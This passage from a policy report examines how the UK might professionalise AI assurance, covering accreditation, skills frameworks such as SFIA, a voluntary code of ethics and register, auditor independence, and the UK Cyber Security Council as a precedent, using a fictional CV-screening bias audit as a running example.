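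By late 2026, at least five certifiers, all from the original seven, held the accreditation. UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2026) for BSI lists the AI standard, as do the UKAS schedules for TÜV UK and NQA. LRQA has announced its accreditation, and Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026) reported ISOQAR's in March.

An employer can therefore already ask a supplier for an accredited certificate, but it cannot use the Consortium's register in this way. The certifier examines how the supplier manages its AI and does not have to establish that the CV scores are fair. A supplier whose bias audit suggested a disadvantage for disabled applicants could still qualify if it had identified the risk and had a proper process for dealing with it. BSI is therefore generous when it describes certification as demonstrating that a client's AI systems "are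 developed and managed responsibly, transparently, and ethically".

The new accreditations do not disprove DSIT's view that the market was not ready for accreditation of assurance firms in general, because the ability to certify a management system does not show that a body can also test an algorithm.

In August 2026 PECB, a company that trains and certifies professionals, announced that it was the first body with UKAS accreditation to certify people who implement and audit AI systems (PECB, 2026). DSIT had found no such body when it wrote the roadmap. The accreditation shows that the routes can be combined, since UKAS assesses the body that certifies people.

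However, PECB's wording is broader than its accreditation. UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2026) for the company lists two AI certificates, Lead Implementer and Lead Auditor, both for ISO/IEC 42001. A certified Lead Auditor has shown that she can audit how an organisation manages AI, but an employer would still need other evidence that she could measure bias in a CV-screening system. The Consortium could fill that gap, but it now has to explain to employers how its credential would differ from one they can already ask for.

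### The accountants' alternative

The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), a professional body, thinks part of the method for assuring AI already exists. In ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025), Esther Mallowah, the body's head of tech policy, welcomed the roadmap's attention to independence, competence and ethics. She added that how assurers do the work is "equally important", and that they can apply existing standards such as ISAE 3000 to AI.

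ISAE 3000 is an international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial information. Accountants use it for subjects as different as carbon emissions and internal controls. The assurer agrees what to examine and which criteria to use, gathers enough evidence to support a conclusion, and reports it, making clear how much confidence the reader should have in it. "Reasonable" assurance requires more evidence than "limited" assurance and supports a stronger conclusion.

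An accountant could use ISAE 3000 to report on whether the CV-screening system met stated criteria for fairness. The standard requires suitable criteria but does not supply them, so somebody would still have to decide how large a gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates is acceptable. Mallowah accepts that it is debatable how far such standards are sufficient and what else assurers might need. ICAEW also has an interest in the standard being used, since its members already know it and would start with an advantage over data scientists who do not.

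Even so, her point exposes a gap in the roadmap's comparison. DSIT objects to certifying methods mainly because particular techniques are unsettled and soon go out of date. That objection applies much less to general rules on evidence and reporting, which assurers can follow whatever technique they use. The Consortium could ask registered assurers to follow such rules before experts agree on how to measure bias.

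## The skills and competencies framework

A competency framework sets out what people in an occupation need to know and be able to do. Employers use one to write job descriptions, colleges to plan courses, and professional bodies to judge applicants. DSIT wanted a framework for AI assurance so that it could see which training was missing and somebody could later design a certificate around it.

To be usable, a framework has to define the roles, list the knowledge and skills each role requires, and set levels so that a trainee does not face the same test as a team leader. It also has to specify what evidence proves that a person has reached a level, because otherwise anyone could claim to meet the framework.

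BCS has described the Consortium's framework only in outline, without roles, levels or sample requirements, and no draft seems to be public.

SFIA (the Skills Framework for the Information Age), an international catalogue of digital skills, is the best available guide to the likely form of the Consortium's skills framework. BCS says the Consortium will draw on SFIA in its work on data standards and international recognition, which includes making the skills framework usable abroad. BCS mentions only frameworks from related fields when describing the skills workstream itself.

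ICAEW's *Where will AI assurance skills come from?* (2025) reported that Dan Howl, BCS's head of policy, recommended SFIA at a conference panel as international and industry-led. BCS has its own reason to favour SFIA, because its SFIAplus skills scheme builds on it. SFIA would still be a sensible starting point whoever led the Consortium, since it already covers audit, testing and risk management.

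### How SFIA works

SFIA lists professional skills, such as audit or machine learning, and describes each one at some or all of seven levels of responsibility. At level 1 a person follows instructions under close supervision. At level 4 she works autonomously and supervises others, and at level 7 she sets an organisation's strategy.

A role combines several skills, each at a stated level, with the background knowledge needed to apply them. SFIA's *Illustrative levelled role archetypes for AI Assurance / AI Governance Role Archetypes* gives four examples for AI: people who build and run systems, people who set the rules and judge the risks, people who help staff adapt, and independent auditors. SFIA requires these roles to be separate so that nobody checks their own work. An independent auditor may not design or repair the controls they examine. The government's introductory guide describes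 an auditor who helped developers fix a biased system, which would break this rule.

Three of the four roles belong inside the organisation that builds or uses the AI. Only the independent auditor resembles the outside assurers the government wants to encourage. Even that role, as described, depends on the organisation having risk staff whose work the auditor can review, and a small supplier of CV-screening software may have none.

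### Two people check the CV-screening system

Suppose the employer hires an assurance firm, which sends a technical tester and a governance auditor. The tester examines the system itself, and the auditor examines how the employer runs it: who approved it, who reviews its scores and what happens to complaints.

The firm could define both jobs using skills from SFIA's catalogue. *Audit* (AUDT) fits the auditor. The nearest match for the tester is *Non-functional testing* (NFTS), which concerns how well a system performs rather than which functions it has.

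| | Governance auditor | Technical tester |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the employer control the system properly, and do its records support what it claims? | Does the system score applicants accurately and fairly? |
| SFIA skill | Audit | Non-functional testing |
| Work at level 4 | Helps plan and carry out the audit, traces problems to their causes and reports on the controls | Chooses the approach, writes and runs the tests, and analyses the results |
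| Added at level 5 | Agrees the scope with management, chooses the methods and combines her findings with other specialists' | Plans testing at every stage and advises on methods and tools |
| Knowledge of AI | How to trace data and models through the system's life, how AI fails in practice, and how to question monitoring records | Statistics, how models behave, and how to measure bias |

Both need to stay independent of the people they check, keep records that another assurer could follow, and explain their findings to a client. Both also need some of SFIA's *Artificial intelligence (AI) and data ethics* (AIDE) skill, which includes assessing how a system could harm people.

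SFIA's description of the tester's skill lists performance, security, reliability and other qualities but not fairness, so her knowledge of bias comes from elsewhere. Someone could reach level 4 by testing whether websites cope with heavy traffic, without ever having measured bias. SFIA's *Illustrative levelled role archetypes for CWA 18398 AI Professional Role Profiles* comes closer. It matches a European list of AI jobs to SFIA's levels, and includes a level 4 "AI Quality & Evaluation Specialist" who analyses evidence on robustness, fairness and explainability. Even this profile doesn't specify which measures of fairness the specialist should know, or when those measures give misleading results.

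The skills of the two roles also have to overlap. Suppose the employer's policy relies on the four-fifths rule, and the shortlisting rates for men and women just pass it. The tester reports the rates accurately, and the auditor confirms that the employer has a fairness policy and follows it. Both have done their jobs, but neither has told the employer that its policy could let unlawful discrimination through. To catch the problem, either the tester must know enough law to question the threshold, or the auditor must know enough statistics to question the result. The firm would also be wise to put a level 5 auditor in charge, since combining specialists' findings is part of that job.

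The Consortium will have to decide the lowest level at which someone counts as a qualified assurer. SFIA's independent auditor begins at level 4, while the European profile of an AI auditor begins at level 3, where the auditor gathers evidence and documents findings by an agreed method. A higher threshold would protect employers, but new graduates would need another way to get experience.

SFIA distinguishes three things that a certificate might confirm about a person. Knowledge means that she understands the subject, which an examination can show. Skill means that she can do the task, perhaps in a simulation or under supervision. Competency means that she does it reliably in real work, with responsibility for the outcome, and showing this requires a record of good results.

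A tester can show knowledge by passing an exam on bias measures, and skill by finding a bias that an examiner has planted in a practice system. Competency is harder to prove because good results are hard to recognise, so a tester could give bad advice for years and still have satisfied clients. Assessors could partly address this by having a second tester repeat some of the work. But any requirement for a long work record will favour people already in assurance, many of whom are self-taught.

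With a year to finish, the Consortium may be tempted to test only knowledge, the easiest of the three to test. A certificate based on knowledge alone could still be useful if clearly labelled as such.

### The research behind the framework

For the 2025 roadmap, DSIT worked with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, to find out what AI auditors need to know. They chose auditing as an example of the wider assurance field. Little is public about the method. DSIT lists a roundtable on auditing skills with assurance providers among the roadmap's sources, but does not say how many took part. The institute does not appear to have published a separate report.

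According to DSIT's summary, every auditor needs to know about AI's risks and how to reduce them, the relevant law and ethics, and the sector in which the system operates. Governance auditors need more leadership and strategy skills, while technical assessors need deeper knowledge of complex AI systems. All should be able to judge a system's effects on society as well as its technical compliance.

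The research also found that providers train auditors themselves, because outside courses are expensive and have little practical use. Official occupational standards, which describe what people in a job should be able to do, include the skills that matter for AI audit. But they do not mention AI assurance or specify which combination of skills it requires. Existing certificates and courses, such as the AI governance certificate from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, might teach some of the skills, but nobody has combined them into a clear route into the job.

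There is disagreement about whether the profession is new. SFIA argues that AI governance and assurance need not be "an entirely new profession", because they apply established skills such as risk management and quality assurance to AI. On this view, a new list of AI skills would make it harder for people to move between fields and would exaggerate how many roles require data science. SFIA has an interest in the argument, since its catalogue consists of general skills. The Turing research nevertheless partly supports this argument, as the individual skills do exist. But employers lack a description of how to combine them and how much an assurer must know about AI. The Consortium could concentrate on writing that description and borrow existing definitions of the individual skills.

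Groves and colleagues provide the most detailed public evidence. Their 15 interviewees worked in external assurance or auditing, model evaluation, technical standards, or training and certification, so probably only a few came from each field. The interviewees broadly agreed that assurers need technical knowledge, a grasp of law and policy, and experience of risk management. They wanted people who could turn a legal requirement into a technical specification. Some valued risk managers because they understand the difference between auditing a client and helping it prepare for an audit.

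Interviewees did not agree on how assurers should apply these skills or how much of each they need. They named a wide range of methods and disciplines when asked about core competencies and practices. They even disagreed about the word "audit". Several with experience in fields such as financial services wanted to reserve it for work with defined standards and consequences, while others used it as shorthand with clients. The Consortium cannot write requirements for an "AI auditor" until it decides what work the term covers.

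Interviewees also doubted that any one person would have deep expertise in all three areas. They preferred a team of specialists to generalists who know a little of each. This is awkward for a policy that starts with individuals, because a register could show that each team member is qualified without showing that the team has all the skills it needs. Groves and colleagues note that a firm seeking accreditation might have to demonstrate its staff's collective skills.

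They recommend dividing certification for individuals into modular "tracks", once the profession has settled which competencies every assurer needs and which belong to particular contexts. An assurer could then qualify in the tracks that match her work and add others as her career develops. For example, a governance auditor and a technical tester might share a module on independence and evidence, then take separate ones on management controls and on measuring bias. This is compatible with DSIT's suggestion that certification could begin with auditing, as one specialism in a wider profession.

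techUK's *Mapping the Responsible AI Profession* (2025) looked at a neighbouring group, the "responsible AI practitioners" who try to make AI ethical and safe, mostly from inside the firms that use it. Buckley (2025), in *Mapping the Responsible AI Profession, A Field in Formation (techUK)*, credits the paper to a working group of about 40 people from techUK's member companies. It identified three gaps:

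- Firms do not agree on what these practitioners should do, where they should sit in the organisation or how much authority they should have.
- There is no structured career path. Practitioners come from philosophy, law, computer science and the social sciences, much as privacy specialists did 20 years ago.
- There are no standard skills or training frameworks, so employers cannot tell which credentials indicate real expertise.

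A skills framework would address the lack of standard skills and could help with career paths. It would do less to give practitioners authority, because a firm can hire a well-qualified practitioner and still ignore her. techUK also warned that ethics work could shrink to box-ticking for compliance, and wanted clear boundaries between ethics, audit and compliance. The shortlisting example shows why these boundaries should not be too rigid.

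In September 2025, techUK and the Ada Lovelace Institute brought together more than 50 people from assurance firms, professional bodies and elsewhere. techUK's *Workshop Round up* (2025) lists priorities including modular tracks and a clearer split between general and specialised competencies. The hosts opened the event by presenting their own findings, and parts of the list repeat *Going pro?* almost word for word. The list is therefore better evidence that practitioners found the proposals acceptable than that they would have reached them independently.

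All of this research records what people in the field think assurers should know, but none of it tests whether assurers with those skills do better work. The Consortium could learn something about this before it finishes by giving people with different backgrounds the same AI system with known faults and seeing who finds them. Even a small trial would help it separate the skills that matter from those that member organisations happen to value.

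### Finance, health and defence

One framework would have to serve auditors of credit-scoring models, cancer-scan software and military systems. Some evidence suggests that skills carry over between sectors. One of Groves and colleagues' interviewees had worked with data scientists from finance, where banks have long had to check their models, and found their expertise valuable in other areas. Independence and the handling of evidence also differ little between sectors.

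Testers need to know the field in which a model is used, as well as how to test it, to judge which errors matter. Cari Miller, who runs the US-based Center for Inclusive Change, told ICAEW's panel that assessing self-driving vehicles is very different from assessing HR systems or cancer-detection tools. A missed tumour and a false alarm have very different consequences, and a tester from a bank might not know how clinicians weigh them.

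Health organisations have already tried adapting general frameworks. FEDIP's *governance risk and compliance*, a set of job profiles for people who work with health information, adapts SFIA's Audit skill to planning and carrying out audits of clinical coding, the system for recording diagnoses and treatments. The adaptation was easy to write because it mainly names what to audit, and someone still has to specify what auditors must know about clinical coding.

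A framework for a single sector can have gaps too. The NHS's *National Competency Framework for Data Professionals version 3 launches* says analysts had found earlier versions a poor match for their work, and users had pointed out missing skills in research and epidemiology. The NHS broadened the framework in March 2026. The NHS needed three versions to describe its own data staff, so the Consortium is unlikely to describe assurers in every sector at the first attempt.

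In defence, an assurer may also need security clearance before she can see the system. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Knack, Shute and Ashurst, 2026) found that several factors were limiting both the supply of assurance and the demand for it. A specialised defence qualification might therefore attract too few candidates to cover its costs.

Modular tracks are the obvious compromise, but three kinds of work in ten sectors would make 30 combinations. DSIT estimates that 12,500 people work in AI assurance, so each combination would have about 400 people, even if everyone qualified and they were spread evenly. Employers would also have to work out which combination they needed, which is the sort of judgement a professional title was meant to spare them.

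The Consortium would do better to write a common core of skills and a few tracks for different types of work, and leave sector knowledge to bodies that already have it. Financial and medical regulators would be natural partners, but none is a core member.

### Keeping up with AI

A new major version of SFIA usually comes out every three years. The next, SFIA 10, is planned for the last quarter of 2027 (SFIA, 2026), a few months after the Consortium's framework is due. The framework could therefore refer to a version that is about to be replaced.

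This may not matter much for auditors. Since July 2026, SFIA (2026) has let users see proposed changes as its staff make them, and the online working version of the Audit skill is marked "unchanged". The description can last because it mentions no technology. It covers identifying risks and collecting evidence, which was good practice before AI and will remain so. But a description this general doesn't help auditors with systems that did not exist when they trained.

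If the supplier replaces its CV-scoring software with an AI agent that interviews applicants, the tester can still compare shortlisting rates for men and women. But she also needs to check whether the agent asks them different questions, and whether it gives the same applicant the same result twice. Requirements detailed enough to cover this would need revising far more often than every three years.

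Frequent revision also has drawbacks. SFIA's *Framework governance* reports a consultation in which users wanted the framework to keep up with practice but worried about the effort of adopting each new version, especially in small teams. Rewording an example is harmless, but adding a skill or changing the levels of an existing one means revising job profiles and assessments. A profession would also have to decide whether people who qualified under the old version still count as competent.

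One participant suggested a stable "SFIA Core", revised every three years, with add-ons for particular fields that could change between revisions. SFIA has not decided whether to adopt the idea, but it would suit AI assurance well. The Consortium could put independence, evidence and basic statistics in the core, and keep measures of bias and tests for AI agents in dated modules. An employer could then see from the dates whether a tester had qualified before AI agents came into use.

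A public body can revise a skills framework continuously if it has staff to do it. Government Digital and Data's *Release notes*, for example, list changes to the civil service's framework for digital jobs as its managers make them. One update added two skills, removed another and introduced a new role. The Consortium has a deadline for delivering its framework, but BCS has not said who would update it afterwards or who would pay.

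## The code of ethics, the register and the path to a recognised profession

The Consortium is writing a code of ethics as well as a skills framework, because a skilled auditor can still soften her findings to keep a client happy. BCS describes the voluntary code as "government-backed", but neither BCS nor the government has explained what that backing will be.

In BCS's *AI assurance leading the AI profession responsibly*, chief executive Sharron Gunn looks forward to practitioners who are "proud to be accountable to a code of ethics", but the code also has to influence practitioners who are less willing to be held to it.

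### How a voluntary code could bind an auditor

A voluntary code has no legal force of its own, but a professional body can enforce it. The body registers practitioners who promise to follow the code and lets them use its title, and it can withdraw both if they break the promise.

Suppose a registered auditor finds that the CV-screening system puts disabled applicants at a disadvantage. The supplier, which is paying her, asks her to omit the finding, and she agrees. The employer buys the system, discovers the defect a year later and wants to complain.

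| Step | What would happen | The Consortium's published task | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing | The auditor promises to follow the code | Write the code | Whether her firm has to sign too |
| Registration | A body checks her skills and lists her | Design the process | Who runs the register, what it costs and how often she must renew |
| Complaint | The employer reports her and the body investigates | None specified | Who may complain, and whether the investigators can see a confidential audit |
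| Removal | A panel strikes her off | None specified | Who sits on the panel, who hears appeals and whether clients find out |

The Consortium may well design the last two steps later, since the code has to cover accountability. But BCS does not list a complaints process or a power of removal among the first year's deliverables, and without them the auditor in this example would lose nothing.

Both steps need formal procedures and people to run them. At the Security Institute, a membership body for security professionals, the chief executive decides whether there is a case to answer, and an ethics committee then considers the allegation. According to the Institute's *Membership Disciplinary Process* (2023), the committee can decide from documents alone, but it invites the member to appear if the case could end in expulsion. CIPFA, a professional body for public sector accountants, has separate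 committees for investigations, discipline and appeals. CIPFA's *The Disciplinary Regulations* (2024) also require members to co-operate with investigations. A body with only a few hundred AI assurers on its register would struggle to fill these roles, and would probably have to use an older body's committees.

Committees also need somebody to bring them evidence. The Chartered Institute for Securities & Investment (CISI), a professional body in finance, reviewed 34 disciplinary cases in 2025/26 and sent seven to a hearing. According to CISI's *Disciplinary Process*, 79% of the cases concerned disciplinary action by a member's employer and 11% involved criminal offences. The rest were complaints against members and breaches of regulation. One published case followed an inspection by the Isle of Man's financial regulator.

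AI assurance has no regulator that inspects audits, and a self-employed auditor has no employer to discipline her. A register of auditors would therefore depend heavily on complaints. Applicants rejected by an audited system have the most reason to complain, but they would rarely know that it had been audited, let alone by whom. The Consortium could reduce this problem by requiring a public summary of each audit that names the auditor, although suppliers would probably resist.

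The Building Safety Regulator (2026) regulates the building control profession in England under the Building Safety Act 2022. Its disciplinary procedure covers both registered inspectors and registered "approvers", the organisations that carry out building control. A voluntary register of individual AI assurers, by contrast, would leave out their firms. If an auditor lost her place on the register, her firm could send the next client a colleague who had never joined.

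### BCS's own code of conduct

BCS already holds its members to a code of conduct, an obvious starting point for the new code of ethics. The existing code groups members' duties under four headings: the public interest, professional competence and integrity, duty to the "relevant authority", and duty to the profession. BCS can investigate a complaint against a member, hold a disciplinary hearing and, in the most serious cases, expel the member.

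Much of this would suit AI assurers. For example, members must not claim competence they lack, so a governance auditor who offered to measure bias without knowing any statistics would break this rule.

The duty to the relevant authority fits auditors less well. The relevant authority is usually the member's employer or client, and members must avoid conflicts of interest with it and keep its information confidential unless it gives permission or the law requires disclosure. These rules suit a programmer, but when a supplier pays for an audit, the supplier is the auditor's relevant authority, while the employer and the applicants rely on her honesty. Her duty to the public interest conflicts with her duty to the supplier, but is too general to settle what she should do when the supplier asks her to drop a finding. A code for assurers could require her to refuse, and to withdraw if the supplier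 insists.

BCS's code also binds only BCS members. AI assurers come from law, statistics, accountancy and elsewhere, so some are already bound by the code of another professional body, while others belong to none. The Consortium will have to decide whether its code applies in addition to existing ones, and which body handles a complaint against an auditor who belongs to two.

### Independence when the client pays

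Independence is the hardest part of the code because the firm being audited often pays for the audit. Even if the firm asks for nothing improper, the auditor knows as she writes her report that bad news may lose her next year's contract.

Without a contract with the supplier, she would not face that pressure, but somebody else would have to pay her. Groves and colleagues point out that people sometimes use "independent audit" whether or not the examined firm pays the auditor. The code could easily clear this up by requiring every report to state who paid for it.

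Accountancy has lived with the same problem for a long time, since companies pay their own auditors. In the UK, auditors have to follow the Ethical Standard of the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the accountancy regulator. Its main protections include these:

- An auditor may not accept a fee that depends on the result of the audit.
- A firm may not audit a client whose fees would regularly exceed 15% of the firm's income. For listed companies the limit is 10%.
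- The partner in charge of a listed company's audit normally has to hand over after five years.
- Firms face limits on selling other services to the companies they audit, partly so that they do not end up checking their own work.

The Standard also includes a test of how an arrangement would look to an objective, reasonable and informed outsider. This matters because most auditors sincerely believe their fees do not influence them.

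An AI code could adopt the ban on result-based fees immediately. The limit on income from one client would be harder to adopt. A firm that earns all its income from audits needs at least seven clients of equal size to stay under 15%, and a new AI assurance firm may have only two. The Consortium could first require firms to disclose the share of their income that comes from each client, then set a limit once the market has grown.

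Even accountancy's rules do not always work. KPMG audited the construction and services company Carillion for 19 years and approved its accounts less than a year before it collapsed in January 2018. In 2023 the Financial Reporting Council fined KPMG £21 million over those audits. It could do so because it has legal powers over audit firms, including the power to obtain their files, but whoever runs a voluntary register will have no such powers.

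Accountants also benefit from having many clients who are required to hire them. For example, in the UK Cyber Security Council's *Trustee Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 March 2025* (2025), the auditor, Moore Kingston Smith, declares that it is independent under the FRC's Ethical Standard and draws attention to a "material uncertainty" that may cast significant doubt on the Council's ability to keep operating. The trustees disclosed the same uncertainty, so there is no sign that they disagreed with the auditor. But if they had wanted the auditor to leave it out, they would have gained little by looking for another, because charity law required an audit and any replacement would have worked to the same standards. The supplier of the CV-screening system, by contrast, can withhold a bad audit and hire a more lenient auditor.

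### The UK Cyber Security Council

The Council, whose finances worried its auditor, is also the government's model for an AI assurance profession. It grew out of the 2016 National Cyber Security Strategy, which called for a more professional workforce. When the government consulted on the idea, almost 70% of respondents thought a council was an appropriate way to achieve its aims, but 41% doubted that it could support itself without government money by 2021, according to the *Government Response to Consultation on Developing the Cyber Security Profession* (2018).

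The UK Cyber Security Council became an independent body in 2021. It still had to appoint permanent leaders and recruit staff to work on ethics and on recognising practitioners (Engineering Council, *UK Cyber Security Council begins as independent body*). It received a Royal Charter in 2022.

The UK Cyber Security Council's main product is a professional standard, the UK Cyber Security Standard for Professional Competence and Commitment. Under the 2023 version, the Council keeps a register with a section for each title and specialism (UK Cyber Security Council, 2023). The four titles are now Associate, Practitioner, Principal and Chartered. The Associate title, for people at the start of their careers, opened to general applications in April 2026 (Salivio, 2026, *UK cyber council launches title for first-time entrants*).

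In teiss' *The Associate Cyber Security Professional registration*, the Council's chief executive, Giles Grant, explained that registration covers more than a certificate, which shows what someone learned at a particular time. Associates must demonstrate competence in five areas, including integrity and communication as well as technical knowledge, and uphold an ethical code. To stay on the register, they must also commit to 75 hours of further training over three years.

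The Council has left most assessment to four licensed bodies. ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security staff, describes the Council's code of ethics in *About The UK Cyber Security Council* as one for its participating organisations. A client with a complaint about an individual might therefore have to start with the organisation that assessed that person. The Consortium could copy this arrangement, which would let BCS, CQI and others keep their own members and procedures but make it harder for an employer to know where to complain.

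Registration has grown slowly. The first cohort had just over 100 people, according to National Technology News' *Cyber Security Council welcomes first cohort of chartered professionals*. The Council approved 231 applications in the year to March 2024 and 386 the following year. Henneker, its chief operating officer, reported in *Tackling the Cyber Skills Gap* that the register had reached 1,000 by the end of 2025. DSIT's *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2025* (2025) put the UK's cyber security workforce at about 143,000 at the end of 2024, so fewer than one in 100 had registered. If the same share of the UK's 12,500 AI assurance workers signed up, an AI assurance register would have fewer than 90 names.

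This comparison is a little harsh, because the UK Cyber Security Council does not yet offer a title in every kind of cyber work. It had planned to cover 16 specialisms by 2025, according to ITPro's *UK government opts against regulation for cyber security standards*, but Henneker counted eight. The government paid for much of the growth. In the year to March 2025, two public schemes helped 306 people pay to register. The Council admits that few people have registered except through pilots, the assessor route or government-funded routes.

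The Council also still depends on government money, so the 41% who doubted in 2018 that it would soon fund itself were right. Restricted grants, mostly from DSIT, provided about £1.1 million of its £1.5 million income that year. Professional titles brought in £223,490, some of which was also public money. A new three-year grant was worth up to £1 million in 2025-26 and shrinks after that. The Council needs its commercial income to grow to fill the gap, and its auditor pointed out that this is uncertain.

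People interviewed for DSIT's skills report had mixed opinions of the standard. A recruiter thought a chartered title would be a reliable sign of expertise, and others liked the clear steps from one level to the next. Critics worried about the cost and about duplicating existing certificates, such as those from CREST, one of the Council's licensed bodies. A large cyber firm called the standard "something the industry doesn't necessarily need". Participants also said its value would depend on how many customers asked for it. Most cyber firms (69%) had heard of the Council.

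The Council itself reported that licensed bodies had too few assessors to handle more candidates, and that there were concerns about the quality of the assessors and their assessments. It responded with a full quality review. A register that admits people on the basis of poor assessments would mislead employers. AI assurance will probably have a worse shortage of assessors at first, because a new profession has hardly any senior members to examine the others.

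When DSIT presented the Council as a model in the 2025 roadmap, it described the standard and the specialisms but left out the size of the register and the cost. DSIT presumably knew about the slow growth, because it was the Council's main funder and had set it performance targets.

The costs matter for AI assurance because the field is much smaller. The Council spent about £1.27 million in the year to March 2025. If an AI register cost as much and all 12,500 workers joined, each would have to pay about £100 a year. If one in ten joined, the fee would be about £1,000. A basic register would cost less, since the Council's spending also covers events and careers programmes. An established body could also save money by sharing its staff and committees with the register, which is the best practical argument for letting BCS run it, even though BCS has an interest in the register being created.

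### What the fifth workstream has to decide

The Consortium's fifth workstream, on building the profession, has to recommend what should follow the first year, including whether to certify assurers or register them. Certification is easier to launch because the examiner's involvement can end once a candidate passes. But a code of ethics needs a continuing relationship with assurers and a body that can withdraw recognition. When the roadmap came out, BCS expected the code and framework to lead to "professional certification". It now calls a register "a likely mechanism" for showing that assurers follow the code.

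In the roadmap, DSIT defined professional registration as something that "a regulated industry authority" grants, but thought it too early to create such an authority. The Consortium can propose a voluntary register without one, but this would offer less than DSIT's definition implies.

The two forms of recognition can also work together. The UK Cyber Security Council has begun mapping existing certificates to its titles to see how far they meet its standard. An AI register could do this from the start, accepting a good certificate as evidence of knowledge and checking experience and conduct separately. That would spare some assurers from having to prove the same thing twice, a common complaint about the cyber titles.

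Groves and colleagues found no agreement among their interviewees about who should give the recognition, and many suggested their own organisation. But the interviewees generally agreed that government or a national accreditation scheme should support certification. Groves and colleagues warn that without this support, organisations with other motives could capture the field.

The workstream also has to decide whether to admit people who check AI inside the firms that build or use it. BCS notes that this work is often spread across risk, technology, legal, compliance and audit teams. Groves and colleagues expect firms to need both in-house and outside checks. One interviewee suggested that an internal team could test a system's components before outsiders checked the whole system against regulations or standards.

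An in-house assurer cannot be independent in the sense accountants use, because the firm pays her entire salary. She can promise to be honest in her findings, and her firm can let her report to the board instead of to the developers. But if she held the same title as an outside auditor, the firm could advertise that a registered professional had checked its CV-screening system without mentioning that she worked there. The register could prevent this by listing in-house and outside assurers under different titles.

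AI auditing will probably be the first specialism, because DSIT considers it more mature than other kinds of AI assurance. Auditing also suits a code with penalties, because an audit has stated criteria and a disciplinary panel can use them to check whether the auditor's evidence supports her conclusion. A panel would find it much harder to decide whether a red-teamer who missed a flaw had been careless or unlucky.

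The government studied certification in other fields before it settled on this approach. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), published when the unit was still called CDEI, covers fields including aviation, healthcare, sustainability and cyber security. It found that effective schemes publish how they assess people or products, adapt as practice changes, and work across borders. In healthcare, for example, patients can sometimes look up treatment results and judge for themselves. Some sustainability labels had little effect because consumers did not recognise them.

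The review also warned against measures that reward the wrong behaviour. A register that judged auditors by client satisfaction would do this, since suppliers tend to be most satisfied with an auditor who finds nothing. The review names few individual schemes and gives no figures for how well they worked, so it is more useful as a list of design problems than as evidence that certification succeeds.

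### Who would stay off the register

BCS's deputy president, Emma Logan, told her Edinburgh audience that professionalism begins when ethical behaviour "is not optional", as O'Sullivan reported. A voluntary register leaves it partly optional, because anyone who dislikes the code can decline to join. The auditors most likely to join are those who already behave well. An auditor who sells suppliers undeserved clean reports would gain little from joining, and no panel could discipline her if she stayed off the register. In its 2023 review, the government suggested that market incentives could attract moderately interested firms, but that the least interested might need "top-down rules".

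A voluntary register could also fail to attract some of the best auditors. One of Groves and colleagues' interviewees described people "in the trenches" who had plenty of expertise and did not need another certificate. Groves and colleagues warn that if these people stayed away, a certificate could become a sign that its holder was new to the work. They also doubt that certification would help clients who cannot tell a demanding credential from an easy one. These concerns come from a small number of interviews, but slow take-up in cyber security makes them more credible.

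Supporters can reply that buyers can make registration matter without a law. The employer could require, in its contract with the supplier, that any bias audit be done by a registered auditor. If enough employers did this, unregistered auditors would struggle to find work, and removal from the register would be a real punishment.

The reply is sound in principle, but experience in cyber security suggests that buyers will not do this unprompted. In 2022 the UK government decided against regulating the cyber profession "at this stage" and looked to industry, regulators and the public sector to support the Council instead. Just over half of respondents to its consultation had opposed a register, although most of the responding organisations favoured one, according to the law firm Wiggin. The government said it might reconsider if too few people took up the standards. A later government policy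 paper made government, regulators and industry responsible for embedding the titles across the workforce.

The government has not made full use of its position as an employer. It promised to map its security careers framework to the Council's titles by 2025, as ISACA reported, but this does not oblige anyone to hold a title. Security staff across the public sector belong to the Government Cyber Profession without having to register for it. The Council, which has tried voluntary registration, now wants registration to be compulsory for all cyber professionals and is looking for opportunities to get it into law.

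With fewer than 90 registered auditors, an employer that insisted on using one might wait months and pay more, but auditors have little reason to register until employers insist. A large buyer could break this deadlock by announcing the requirement well in advance. For instance, government departments could give two years' notice that a registered auditor must lead any audit of a high-stakes AI system they buy. Suppliers could still look for the most lenient auditor on the register, so the complaints process would still have to work.

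Groves and colleagues conclude that any certification scheme, whoever runs it, will need a way to enforce its rules against malpractice. Two of their interviewees suggested that regulators could do this. Even without new licensing powers, a regulator that found a screening system discriminatory could tell the register's operator who had audited it, if the law allowed. The operator would then have some evidence against bad auditors that did not depend on a client's complaint, though only against those who had joined the register.

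## What assurance providers need to see

Even a registered auditor with a good code of ethics can examine only what the firm that owns the system lets her see. The Consortium's third workstream should list the information auditors need, in a document that BCS calls "Requirements on information access".

That title could mislead, because firms will not have to provide anything on the list. Guidelines for firms would come later. In summer 2027, an employer might therefore have a list of things to ask a supplier for, but no new right to receive them.

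### Five kinds of information

DSIT's roadmap lists five kinds of information that an outside assurer may need. For the CV-screening system, they would look something like this:

- *Limits of use*: the jobs, languages and types of applicant that the supplier designed the system to handle.
- *Inputs and outputs*: the CVs in the training data, the CVs that applicants submit, and the scores that come back.
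- *The algorithm and its parameters*: the procedure that produced the model, and the numbers inside the model that determine, for instance, how much a degree adds to a score.
- *Oversight and change management*: how the supplier monitors the system, and what it has updated or repaired since the launch.
- *Governance documents*: who approved the system, who answers for it and what policies they follow.

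The list covers the system and its management, but a bias audit also needs facts about the applicants. To compare men with women, the auditor has to know each applicant's sex, which CVs do not reliably show. The employer may have it on equal opportunities forms, while the supplier probably has no record of it. A useful map would therefore have to show what each piece of information is and who holds it.

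DSIT describes access as a range, from "white box" access to the system's inner workings to access to relevant documents only. It left the Consortium to work out which level each type of assurance needs. A single scale is a simplification, because an auditor could receive every parameter of a model and still not know what the supplier built it to do.

### One audit at three levels of access

In a fictional example, 300 women and 700 men apply for jobs, and the system shortlists 60 of the women and 210 of the men.

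An auditor who receives only documents will see policies, change records and the supplier's own test reports, but not those results. The AI audit toolkit from the ICO, the data protection regulator, lists documents such as organisation charts, job descriptions, sample employment contracts and minutes of meetings about privacy. The auditor can establish from such documents that somebody is responsible for bias and that the employer uses the system for the jobs it was meant for. She may also find a serious problem, such as an untested update.

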